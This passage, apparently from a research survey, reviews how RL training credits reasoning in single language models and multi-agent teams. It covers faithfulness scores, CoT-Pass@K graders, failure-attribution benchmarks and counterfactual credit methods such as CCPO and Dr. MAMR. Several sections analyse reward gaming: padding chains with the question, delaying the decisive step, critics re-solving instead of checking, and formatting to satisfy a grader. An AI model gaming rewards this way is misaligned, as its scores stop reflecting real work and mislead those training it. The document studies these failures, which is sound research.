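One remedy is to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and collected worked solutions from o3-mini, a stronger model. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions but not the final answers. After reinforcement learning, the approximate scores were:

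| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off around 30% without worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger numbers of them. Even two to eight solutions raised both scores, though so few can hardly teach a whole task. They probably show the model what a concrete step looks like, which gives reinforcement learning something useful to reinforce.

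The other remedy needs no worked solutions. It adds one of the two scores to the reward:

total reward = score for the answer + weight × score for the chain

A weight of 1 worked best. Rewarding either score generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The added reward did not reliably help on tasks the model could hardly ever solve at the start, because this reward contains no information about how to solve them.

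A model could game such a reward. The easiest way to raise sufficiency is to repeat the question in the chain, so Yu and colleagues also evaluated the trained models with a stricter version of the measure that first removes any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. This check doesn't rule out a similar problem with causal importance, which a model can raise by delaying the decisive step until the end of the chain, without reasoning any better.

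### Why a high score doesn't make the steps correct

Causal importance measures influence on the result, and sufficiency measures how well a reader can follow the text. Neither involves checking the steps, so in the running example, a chain that reaches 40 by the false rule can score high on both.

Yu and colleagues' own examples include a case like this. In a problem from MATH, the model must find the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square standing on one corner, with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. After training, the model gave the correct area but wrongly described the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. The paper presents this chain as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning after training, and it is easier to follow than the earlier one.

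Rewarding reasoning for its influence on the answer can also produce nonsense that the model then relies on. One model trained for causal importance was asked for the fewest swaps needed to make a string of zeros and ones alternate. It wrote two lists of unexplained three-digit numbers, said that the second list would give the minimum, and answered 557.

### Counting an answer only if a grader accepts the reasoning

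Wen and colleagues found that reasoning improved during training, as measured by CoT-Pass@K. This is a variant of Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the correct answer. CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and a model grader, which checks the chain of thought for errors, also accepts it. Earlier work had shown that a base model often catches up with its trained version on Pass@K when K is large, and some researchers concluded that training merely makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues introduced the new measure because they suspected that many of the base model's extra correct answers came from bad reasoning.

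Both measures use the same formula, where G is the number of attempts sampled and S is the number that count as successes:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (ways to choose K of the G − S failures) / (ways to choose K of the G attempts)

Of the four planner and solver rollouts introduced at the start, A and B give the correct answer, but B uses the false rule. For two attempts, Pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. If the grader rejects B, only A counts, and CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

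An eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 graded each chain of thought three times. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

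The grader can catch faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, as it did in one of the base model's AIME solutions. The problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model claimed that the rhombus must be a square and placed the intersection of its diagonals on the curve instead of at the origin, yet still reached the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves to see when the reasoning improved. Among correct answers, the share with a reasoning chain the grader accepted rose slowly from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but the grader still rejected a substantial share of those solutions.

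This evidence depends on the grader being reliable, and *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) found that it was not. The grader accepted 90% of untouched solutions and 92% of the same solutions after the researchers had changed a number in the middle. They did not check how much each change mattered, so the grader might still catch conceptual errors, such as assuming that a rhombus must be a square. But some of the improvement that Wen and colleagues measured may be in how sound the reasoning looks rather than how sound it is.

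Using a more recent grader, Taşaltı and colleagues found that requiring an accepted reasoning chain as well as a correct answer lowered the success rate over 64 attempts by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The smaller drop could mean that the newer models reason better, that their errors are more convincing, or that they produce more correct attempts per question, since only one has to be accepted.

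### Why the two studies differ

The results of Yu and colleagues and of Wen and colleagues contradict each other less than they seem to. A chain can be correct even if the model doesn't use it, so a good grader can accept a chain that has no causal effect on the answer. And because CoT-Pass@K counts a question as solved if one of K attempts has an accepted chain, it can rise while most of the other chains remain flawed. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, note that the choice of measure can reverse conclusions about whether training improves reasoning. They treat CoT-Pass@K as evidence about a model's behavior, not as an explanation of how it reaches its answers.

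The tasks probably matter at least as much. A small model can learn to rotate a matrix or count letters without writing out intermediate steps, but a model can solve few AIME problems this way unless it has memorized the answer or can estimate it. In the MATH experiment, Yu and colleagues' own measures improved under an outcome reward, which supports this explanation.

The studies also differ in model size and training tasks. Yu and colleagues trained models with at most 7 billion parameters, one task at a time, while Wen and colleagues studied a model with 32 billion, trained on about 17,000 varied mathematics problems. A shortcut that works for 20,000 matrix rotations is of little use on such a mixture. No experiment here varies size, tasks and measure separately, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

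### What carries over to teams

If a solver can do a task alone, the planner's messages could shrink to a placeholder, as the Llama model's reasoning did on Futoshiki. The check that Yu and colleagues ran on single models could be adapted to teams by training a solver without a planner and comparing it with the full team. If the solver does as well alone, the team didn't need the planner's messages for that task.

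Both scores need adapting for a team, which has more links that can fail. The planner's private reasoning may or may not affect its message, and the message may or may not affect the solver's answer. Causal importance, as Yu and colleagues define it, covers only the reasoning and answer of one model. Truncating the planner's message at each token and measuring the change in the solver's answer would test the link between agents. Sufficiency is easier to adapt because a message already has an outside reader. But that reader usually has the question too, so a message can be useful to the solver and still score 0.

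The percentages from single-model studies don't carry over to teams, because they depend on what a model can do without its own reasoning, whereas in a team they would depend on what the solver can do without the planner. A planner that recalls an answer and invents a justification can also mislead a solver that would have reasoned correctly by itself, a harm that single-model studies cannot detect.

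## Records of multi-agent runs: where arguments and results part

A team of agents leaves a log of every message, so an obvious way to assign credit is to read the log. Researchers have done this mostly for failures, to find which agent went wrong and at which step. Other studies compare what agents write with the results they get or with what they do next. None of this work trains the agents, and much of it only observes them. Observation can show that good arguments and good results are correlated, but showing that one causes the other requires an intervention.

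### Labeling the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that much of this research uses. It contains 184 logs of teams failing to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

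Each log has a label giving the agent and step of the decisive error. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the label gives the earliest one.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labels. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first decisions and discussed those until everyone agreed. They didn't rerun any of the teams, so each label is a judgment about what would have happened.

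The definition also leaves room for disagreement, because which agent is to blame depends on what we assume about the agents that act later. Suppose a planner proposes a bad method and the solver then makes an arithmetic error. If we correct the plan and assume that the later work is also correct, the team succeeds and the planner is to blame. But if we correct the plan and let the same solver continue, it may still make the arithmetic error, and the team may fail.

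### How well models recover the labels

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the decisive errors in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by checking one step at a time, and by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. These averages include tests in which GPT-4o also saw the correct answer to the question. Without that answer, none of the three methods found the step more often than random guessing across all the logs combined.

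*Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, October 2025) introduced a hierarchical method called ECHO. For any given step, it keeps the full text of the neighboring steps, the main reasoning from steps two or three away, short summaries of steps four to six away, and only milestones from the rest. Three model analysts with different instructions, such as to demand clear proof or to look for patterns, then examine the log independently and vote. Each vote counts in proportion to the analyst's stated confidence.

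The best results of 2026 come from methods that trace how information moved through the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) works backward from the wrong answer through the steps that fed into it, and also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps relied on the output of which earlier ones, mark suspicious steps and follow their effects.

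In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a team had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a correct ranking at step 12, but at step 16 another agent replaced the tenth film, *Demon Slayer*, with the eleventh. The team answered five at step 19, when the correct count was six. The method correctly attributed the error to step 16, where the agent misread the ranking, rather than to step 19, where the error became visible.

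The table combines results from the two parts of Who&When, weighted by the number of logs in each. It covers tests in which the method wasn't given the correct answer.

| Method | Model | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 24% | 14% |
| Whole log at once (May 2025) | GPT-4o | 52% | 10% |
| One step at a time (May 2025) | GPT-4o | 28% | 13% |
| Banerjee and colleagues (October 2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 27% |
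| Liao and colleagues (October 2026) | GPT-4o | 69% | 45% |
| Deng and colleagues (October 2026) | GLM-5.2 | 72% | 53% |

The low scores of 2025 are therefore out of date, and better models are only a small part of the reason. Liao and colleagues used the same model as the original study, GPT-4o. GLM-5.2, a much newer model, found only 18% of the steps when Deng and colleagues simply showed it the whole log.

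Some of the progress may come from closer agreement with the three experts rather than better knowledge of causes. Liao and colleagues' method includes rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out, and these rules are partly conventions about responsibility. The newest method also improves on plain prompting mostly in choosing between nearby steps. With GLM-5.2, it came within three steps of the label in 72% of logs, compared with 69% for plain prompting.

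Training often requires identifying the exact message at fault, because the next message may come from a different agent. Naming the right agent isn't enough either. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may speak many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong message. A penalty based on that result would discourage a harmless message.

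Errors of this kind matter less when results are added up over many runs. All three of the 2025 methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error in Magentic-One. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, though not which of its messages to penalize.

Models locate errors far better when researchers plant them, as in the successor benchmark, Who&When Pro. On 300 of its text logs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step 80% of the time, compared with 70% for plain prompting of the same model. Planted errors may be easier to spot, but their locations are also known, which suggests that some of the difficulty in the original benchmark comes from its labels.

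### Testing a diagnosis by running it again

Liao and colleagues call the last stage of their method counterfactual verification, but in that stage a model only judges whether a repair would have worked. A stronger test would be to make the repair and run the team again.

*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step, reruns everything that depends on it, and holds the step responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. A harmless step can meet this criterion by chance. If each rerun has a 10% chance of success whatever the replacement, at least one of five will succeed 41% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this by having the same model write the step again and comparing the distribution of outcomes, with confidence intervals.

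Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, study single agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock records in a simulated company. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The simulator restores the exact state before that step, and the original agent continues five times with the new action and five times with its old one, which serves as a placebo to control for luck. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

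Across 62 failed runs, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, the most of 13 models, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. This is good evidence that models can often find an action that would have saved a run, but weaker evidence that they can find the original mistake, because a well-chosen later action can also make up for an earlier error. The test measures influence on the result, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an action can have this influence without being the earliest cause.

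Finding the error after a failure is also easier than noticing it in time. Canale and Soulis had five models monitor runs as they happened and allowed each to replace one irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol was the worst at this, although it was among the best at diagnosing known failures.

All of these methods start from a failed run. A false argument that led to the right answer, like the planner's false rule in rollout B, has no decisive error by definition, so it never enters the data. Assigning blame for failures more accurately could keep training from penalizing a sound plan for the solver's arithmetic errors, but training could still reward an unsound plan that worked.

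### Rated reasoning and investment returns

Researchers have to score arguments and results separately to find cases where a good argument led to a bad result, or the reverse. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that debate how to invest. The agents, most of them running on GPT-5-mini, have roles such as macroeconomic or technical analyst. They propose portfolios at the start of a quarter, criticize one another's proposals and revise their own. The simulation then holds the final portfolio for the quarter, using historical prices.

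GPT-5 graded the agents' reasoning from 0 to 1 on logic, evidence, treatment of alternatives and causal claims, without knowing how the investments turned out. The main measure of success was the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a risk-free investment by the volatility of the returns.

More structured prompts raised the average reasoning grade from 0.72 to 0.84. Across 210 runs with an average grade of 0.84, the grade had almost no correlation with the Sharpe ratio (r = 0.07) or the total return (r = 0.03). But the grades in these runs hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.023, while the Sharpe ratio had a standard deviation of 1.65. The correlations therefore don't show whether raising the grade from 0.72 to 0.84 improved either measure.

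Comparing paired runs is more informative. The 210 runs form 105 pairs in which both runs faced the same market but only one had an intervention in the debate. Within pairs, changes in the grade again did not predict changes in the Sharpe ratio (r = −0.02). If the relationship is linear, the data are consistent with a 0.12 rise in the grade changing the Sharpe ratio by anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.3.

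Huang and colleagues also compared prompts directly by averaging the portfolios of three agents that didn't debate. Over 35 market scenarios, the average Sharpe ratio didn't clearly differ between basic prompts (0.99) and the most structured ones (1.04). The structured prompts mainly made the agents more cautious, raising the share of money they kept in cash from 8% to 17%. So any benefit of the higher grades was probably small, though the study can't show that it was zero.

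It is also doubtful that the higher grades meant sounder reasoning. The structured prompts required much of what the grading criteria covered, such as cited evidence and explicit causal claims. The grade for evidence rose from 0.51 to 0.85, while the grade for logic fell from 0.87 to 0.82. A team trained on the average grade would have learned to produce the format that the grader rewarded.

Markets are a harsh test of reasoning because the agents used only public information, which prices already largely reflect, so even excellent reasoning may earn little. The success rates after sound and unsound arguments (α and β in the earlier calculation) may therefore be nearly equal. The same grades might predict success much better in mathematics.

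### What noisy results imply for a reward

Noise unrelated to the argument doesn't change the average direction of training, but it can hide that direction for a long time. If better reasoning raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.1, a standard test would need about 4,300 runs with better reasoning and 4,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. This assumes that results vary as much as they do in Huang and colleagues' data and that every run faces a different market.

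The differences within pairs of runs in the same market imply that about 97% of the variation in the Sharpe ratio came from what the two runs shared, mainly the market. Comparing runs within pairs would therefore reduce the number needed for the same test to only about 130 pairs. GRPO makes this kind of comparison automatically.

But one kind of luck remains, because all rollouts that start in the same quarter face the same future. If energy stocks happened to rise, even bad arguments for buying them would tend to earn a positive advantage. Sampling more rollouts wouldn't fix this. Only more quarters would help, and Huang and colleagues' 35 scenarios cover just 12. A reward based on such results would need many independent outcomes for each type of decision before it was much use for judging the arguments.

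Keeping agents from converging seems to have helped the debates more than asking them to improve their arguments. When two agents' portfolios became too similar, one intervention made them revise again and limited how far they could move. It raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.14 (p = 0.028). Asking agents to repair weak causal reasoning changed the ratio by −0.09, which could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is valuable when it preserves independent opinions. This is plausible, but the gain nearly disappeared with a third agent, and the researchers tested many configurations, so I would treat it as a hypothesis.

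### When debating agents change their answers

Debate can improve an answer only if at least one model changes its position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, recorded how often this happened on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Two or three models first answered independently and then replied to one another. With each reply, a model reported how much it agreed with the other's message and which answer it now preferred.

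The tone of the instructions had a large effect on what the models said but much less on their answers. Models told to seek common ground strongly agreed with 71% to 96% of the messages they answered, depending on the committee, compared with 10% to 19% when they were told to test each position. In two-member debates, models switched answers in only 4% to 5% of turns, and in all the committees they ended with their original answer more than nine times out of ten.

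The switches were concentrated in one situation. When the other model had objected and the model then strongly agreed with the objection, it changed its answer every time in two of the three types of committee and 55% of the time in the third. When it kept disagreeing, it switched at most 3% of the time. These figures sound like evidence of persuasion, but the model wrote its agreement and its new answer together. Strong agreement with an objection is almost the same event as a change of mind, so it can't explain the change. (There were also only 16 to 20 such turns in each type of committee.)

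Qian therefore ran an experiment, secretly telling one model to oppose the message it was answering. The share of recipients whose replies leaned toward disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but the share that changed their answer was 7.7%, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. Because this was an experiment, we can say that the added opposition caused the change in what recipients said and had little effect on which answers they chose.

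Heated argument in a transcript is thus poor evidence that the messages affected the answers, and rewarding a model for expressing disagreement or winning another model's praise might not change the team's answers. Qian suggests that the models had little new information to offer each other because they shared the same prompt and much the same knowledge. In one case, a model switched its answer after the other pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first had not considered.

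Survey questions have no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the models were right to keep their answers. Models might change their answers more often on a mathematics problem, where a critic can point to a specific false step. Any method that uses debate for training has to distinguish these corrections from cases where a model just gives in.

### From observation to belief to action

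Even a single agent's stated reasons can be a poor guide to its choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three games with hidden information: a repeated two-choice game against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a simplified form of poker, and a word game in which one player hides their identity.

The study measured the models' beliefs in two ways. One was to ask the model directly, for example, how likely its opponent was to make each choice. The other was to train a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts the hidden fact from the model's internal activity. In four of five cases, the probe was more accurate than the model's own report. The models therefore had information that their statements didn't convey, but it became less accurate when the model had to combine several inferences.

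There was a second gap between belief and action. Suppose choice A earns 3 points if the opponent also chooses A and nothing otherwise, while choice B always earns 2. A player who believes the opponent will choose A 80% of the time should choose A, which earns 2.4 points on average. In the repeated game, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best choice given the belief the probe had found. That choice would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The same pattern held for the beliefs the models stated.

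A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Sobotka and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity to push it toward a different belief. The beliefs do influence the choices, but weakly. In the repeated game, choices moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the effect on gpt-oss was no better than chance.

In the repeated game, models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, so models that reason at length before acting may show a smaller gap. But writing the beliefs from the probe into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably without reliably raising their payoffs. A planner can likewise describe a situation correctly and still choose badly, and rewarding it for the accurate description would not necessarily improve the choice.

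## Training experiments: crediting an agent by removing its message

Reading a log can suggest which message decided a run, but running the team again without that message is a better test. Several training methods use this test to compute the reward. They credit each agent with its marginal contribution, which is the team's result with the agent's message minus the result without it. Training then reinforces the messages that improved the result instead of every message in a successful run.

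### What to compare a message with

Researchers used this kind of credit long before they trained teams of language models. The difference rewards of Wolpert and Tumer (2001) compare a team's result with the result after removing one agent or replacing its action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster et al., 2018) introduced a subtler comparison. As *CASI* (Cheng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes it, the method holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages over all the actions the one agent could have taken.

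credit of an action = expected result with that action − average expected result over the agent's possible actions

The two baselines can give the same message different credit. The earlier planner's sound plans succeed 80% of the time and its unsound plans 60%. Suppose the solver alone succeeds 50% of the time. A sound plan gets +0.1 and an unsound one −0.1 when measured against the planner's own average, as in C3. They get +0.3 and +0.1 when measured against the solver alone, because here even an unsound plan is better than none. The gap between the plans is 0.2 either way, and GRPO's updates depend only on that gap.

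Holding the other agents' actions fixed makes sense when all the agents act at once. In a pipeline, it would also fix the solver's answer, so the planner would always get zero credit. The later agents therefore have to generate new responses after a message is removed, which takes a lot of compute with language models.

### CCPO: the pair against the solver alone

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the final answer. For each problem, their method, CCPO, runs the pair four times and also has the Solver answer four times from the problem alone. (They also test a variant, SEPO, in which the agents grade themselves and each other.) The Thinker's credit is:

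Thinker's credit = reward of the pair − reward of the Solver alone

With rewards of 1 and 0, the credit is +1 if only the pair succeeds, −1 if only the lone Solver succeeds, and 0 if the two results agree. CCPO then squashes the credit into a bounded range and compares it with the credits of the other three rollouts.

Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver gets a mixture of the pair's score and the score it earns working alone. The two count equally when the Thinker has made no difference on average, and the pair's score counts for more as the Thinker becomes more helpful.

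### Why the baseline must not depend on the Thinker's text

Li and colleagues prove that in CCPO, subtracting the lone Solver's reward doesn't change the average direction of the Thinker's training, provided that this reward doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote in that rollout. The subtraction then lowers the reward for every message the Thinker could have written by the same amount, so it favors none of them. Ben-Gal and Tong proved the same result for such baselines in general.

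A baseline that depends on the text can reverse which plans training favors. In the example above, suppose an experimenter deletes the plan but leaves the planner's notes where the solver can see them. The solver then succeeds 75% of the time with the notes from a sound plan and 45% of the time with the notes from an unsound one. The credit is 0.80 − 0.75 = +0.05 for a sound plan and 0.60 − 0.45 = +0.15 for an unsound one. Training would favor unsound plans because their less helpful notes lower the baseline, which raises the planner's credit.

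CCPO avoids this problem by running the lone Solver separately. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, avoid rerunning the debate by asking agents at the end to answer again while ignoring one participant. But the agents have already read the messages they are supposed to ignore, so the method could have the same problem if it were used as a training baseline. Cui and colleagues use it to assess agents, not to train them.

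The proof also limits what CCPO can do for the Thinker. All four messages belong to the same problem, so the lone Solver's expected reward is the same for each, and comparing the messages with one another cancels it. What remains is the luck of the particular solo run that CCPO pairs with each message, as these four rollouts show:

| Pair's answer | Solo answer paired with it | Thinker's credit | Advantage under CCPO | Advantage under a shared reward |
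|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 | +1.41 | +1 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | −1.41 | −1 |

The first two messages both led to the right answer, but only the first gets credit. If the solo answers had come in a different order, the second would have gotten it instead. Li and colleagues show that the subtraction can reduce noise compared with having no baseline, but GRPO already uses the group's average as a baseline, and also subtracting the result of a single solo run mostly adds noise. That noise averages out over many rollouts, so the Thinker still learns to write whatever makes the pair succeed more often, just as it would with a shared reward.

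### What CCPO gained and lost

The results are mixed. The table gives accuracy in percent with a shared reward and then with CCPO, both using GRPO.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.0 → 61.0 | 51.8 → 53.4 | 75.4 → 77.6 | 78.0 → 79.4 |
| AMC23 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 42.5 → 52.5 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 58.7 → 57.4 |
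| Minerva Math | 13.6 → 14.7 | 16.5 → 20.2 | 24.6 → 26.1 | 26.8 → 27.9 |
| AIME25 | – | – | 13.3 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 6.7 |

CCPO did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons, including all four on MATH500, which resembles the training problems. The large swings on AMC23 mean little, because it has only 40 problems and each result comes from a single training run. The fall from 57.5% to 45.0% is only five problems. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained with a different optimizer, GSPO, scored lower on MATH500 with CCPO (84.4%) than with the shared reward (87.0%).

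CCPO also used more compute. Four runs of the pair take eight generations, and the solo runs add four more. Li and colleagues say they did not match compute, so shared-reward training might have achieved part of the gain if it had been given 50% more generations.

Another of their tests suggests that some of the gains came from the Solver's reward. After training with CCPO, they removed the Thinker and measured the Solver alone on MATH500. The Qwen2.5-7B Solver scored 76.0%, which is 1.6 points below the full CCPO pair but above the 75.4% of the pair trained with a shared reward. The Llama Solver alone slightly beat its shared-reward pair, by 52.0% to 51.8%. Only the smallest Qwen model did much worse without its Thinker, falling from 61.0% to 56.4%. CCPO directly rewards the Solver for succeeding alone, so for the two larger models it may have improved the Solver more than it improved the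 Thinker's arguments.

### Crediting critics for beating the first answers

*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar subtraction to critics. Three generators answer a problem independently, then three critics read those answers and each give a new one. A critic earns 2 points for a correct answer, plus or minus up to half a point for length. Its advantage is this reward minus twice the share of generators that were right.

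The aim is to reward critics for correcting the generators instead of agreeing with them. Leaving length aside, a correct critic gets +2 and an incorrect one 0 if every generator was wrong, and 0 and −2 if every generator was right. In both cases, a correct critic gets exactly 2 points more than an incorrect one. The generators' accuracy doesn't depend on what the critic writes, so subtracting it leaves the average direction of training unchanged, as in CCPO. Compared with standard GRPO, the method mainly changes how much each problem counts, because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

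The experiments fit this reading. Training raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.9% to 41.9%. The debate format was the same before and after training. Critics trained with the ordinary GRPO advantage reached 41.1%, and the 0.8-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

Pulici and colleagues put more weight on how often the critics corrected the generators' consensus. This happened on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for the untrained model. But they don't report the figure for critics trained with the ordinary advantage, a comparison that would isolate the effect of the subtraction. The measure also depends on how many mistakes the generators make. Open-RS2, another model they tested, reached 19.3% although its overall accuracy was slightly below the untrained model's.

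A critic in this system can receive the full reward without identifying any error, by ignoring the earlier solutions and solving the problem again.

### Lazy agents

A shared reward can also lead an agent to stop contributing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in ReMA, a system where a meta-thinking agent plans and monitors while a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The two agents take turns, share weights and receive the same final reward.

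In one run, the agents had to find how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged. The meta-thinking agent noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent replied with a blank message. When the meta-thinking agent said they were finished, the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260, and a partner that had counted the letters would probably have caught the mistake.

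To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell toward zero during ReMA's training, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Training lowered the 7-billion-parameter pair's score on MATH500 from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions that forbade empty replies raised it to 75.6%, about the same as a single model trained with GRPO (75.5%).

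Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, in which ReMA divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the run to stop long runs from dominating. If a two-turn run and a six-turn run both succeed with an advantage of +1, each turn gets 1/2 in the short run and only 1/6 in the long one. The opening message of the short run is therefore reinforced three times as strongly as that of the long run. Because runs with a lazy agent tend to be short, their successes tend to be reinforced more strongly.

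This explanation is incomplete, because the same division applies to failures. Zhang and colleagues write that a short failed run gets the smaller penalty, but their formula gives it the larger one, −1/2 per turn instead of −1/6. If a given choice always led to runs of the same length, the division would change how fast the model learns but not which choice it learns to prefer.

The bias appears when the length of a run depends on whether it succeeds. Suppose half of all runs succeed, so that the advantages are +1 and −1. One habit also succeeds half of the time, with successes taking two turns and failures taking six. Its average update is 1/2 × 1/2 − 1/2 × 1/6 = +0.17. A more careful habit, whose successes take six turns because the agents check their work and whose failures take two, gets −0.17 with the same success rate. Dividing by the number of turns favors habits that succeed quickly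 and fail slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that lazy runs were shorter during the first 20 training steps, but this comparison doesn't separate successes from failures, so it doesn't show whether laziness fits this pattern.

### Rewarding influence and restarts

Their own method, Dr. MAMR, drops the division and adds two rewards to the usual advantage, each with a weight of 0.1. To compute the first, which is for influence, the method masks one message and measures how much that changes the probability of the message that came next. A single comparison depends on wording and luck, so the method averages the result over all messages in the batch that express nearly the same idea, using a small model to measure similarity of meaning. Zhang and colleagues call this Shapley-inspired, but it doesn't compare different subsets of the team.

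The formula in the paper has the wrong sign for its purpose:

influence = log(probability of the next message with this one masked) − log(probability with it visible)

If the next message has a probability of 0.5 with the current message in context and 0.1 without it, the current message clearly matters. Yet its score is log 0.1 − log 0.5 = −1.61, while a blank message that changes nothing scores 0. The method then rescales the scores, which preserves their order, and adds them with a positive weight. As written, it would therefore reward agents for messages that have no effect. The reported influence of both agents rose during training, so the code probably uses the opposite sign, but anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would need to check the sign.

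Even with the right sign, the score measures only the effect on the next message. It doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right, so a false claim that the other agent builds on can score as high as a true one. The score can discourage blank replies, but only the outcome reward connects it to correctness.

The second reward is for restarting. Longer conversations give the reasoning agent more chances to get stuck on its own early mistakes, so Dr. MAMR lets it write a special marker, discard its earlier messages and begin again. To score a restart, the method masks those earlier messages and measures how the probability of the final answer changes. The restart earns +1 if masking makes a correct answer more probable or a wrong answer less probable, and −1 in the opposite cases. This uses removal more sensibly than the influence score does, because the reward's sign depends on whether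 the answer was correct.

The base model rarely restarted on its own, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted bad steps followed by a restart. Their illustration of the result is less convincing than they suggest, because the restart corrected nothing. The agent had to find the area of a quadrilateral whose corners lie where two parabolas meet a circle. It found the four correct corners, restarted, found the same corners again, and gave the right final answer.

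The full method reached 78.4% on MATH500 (78.6% in the main results). Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.4%, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single model trained with GRPO. ReMA's training also collapsed after 150 steps, its reward falling to zero, while Dr. MAMR's remained stable. Removing each part in turn gave these results:

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
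|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| Still dividing by the number of turns | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| No influence reward | 13.3% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% |
| No restart reward | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the differences in its column amount to one or two answers. The OlympiadBench results are more informative, and the influence reward made the largest difference there, at 7 points. This is decent evidence that keeping both agents active helps a team find correct answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether the arguments in the messages also became more reliable.

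### When two agents supply the same lemma

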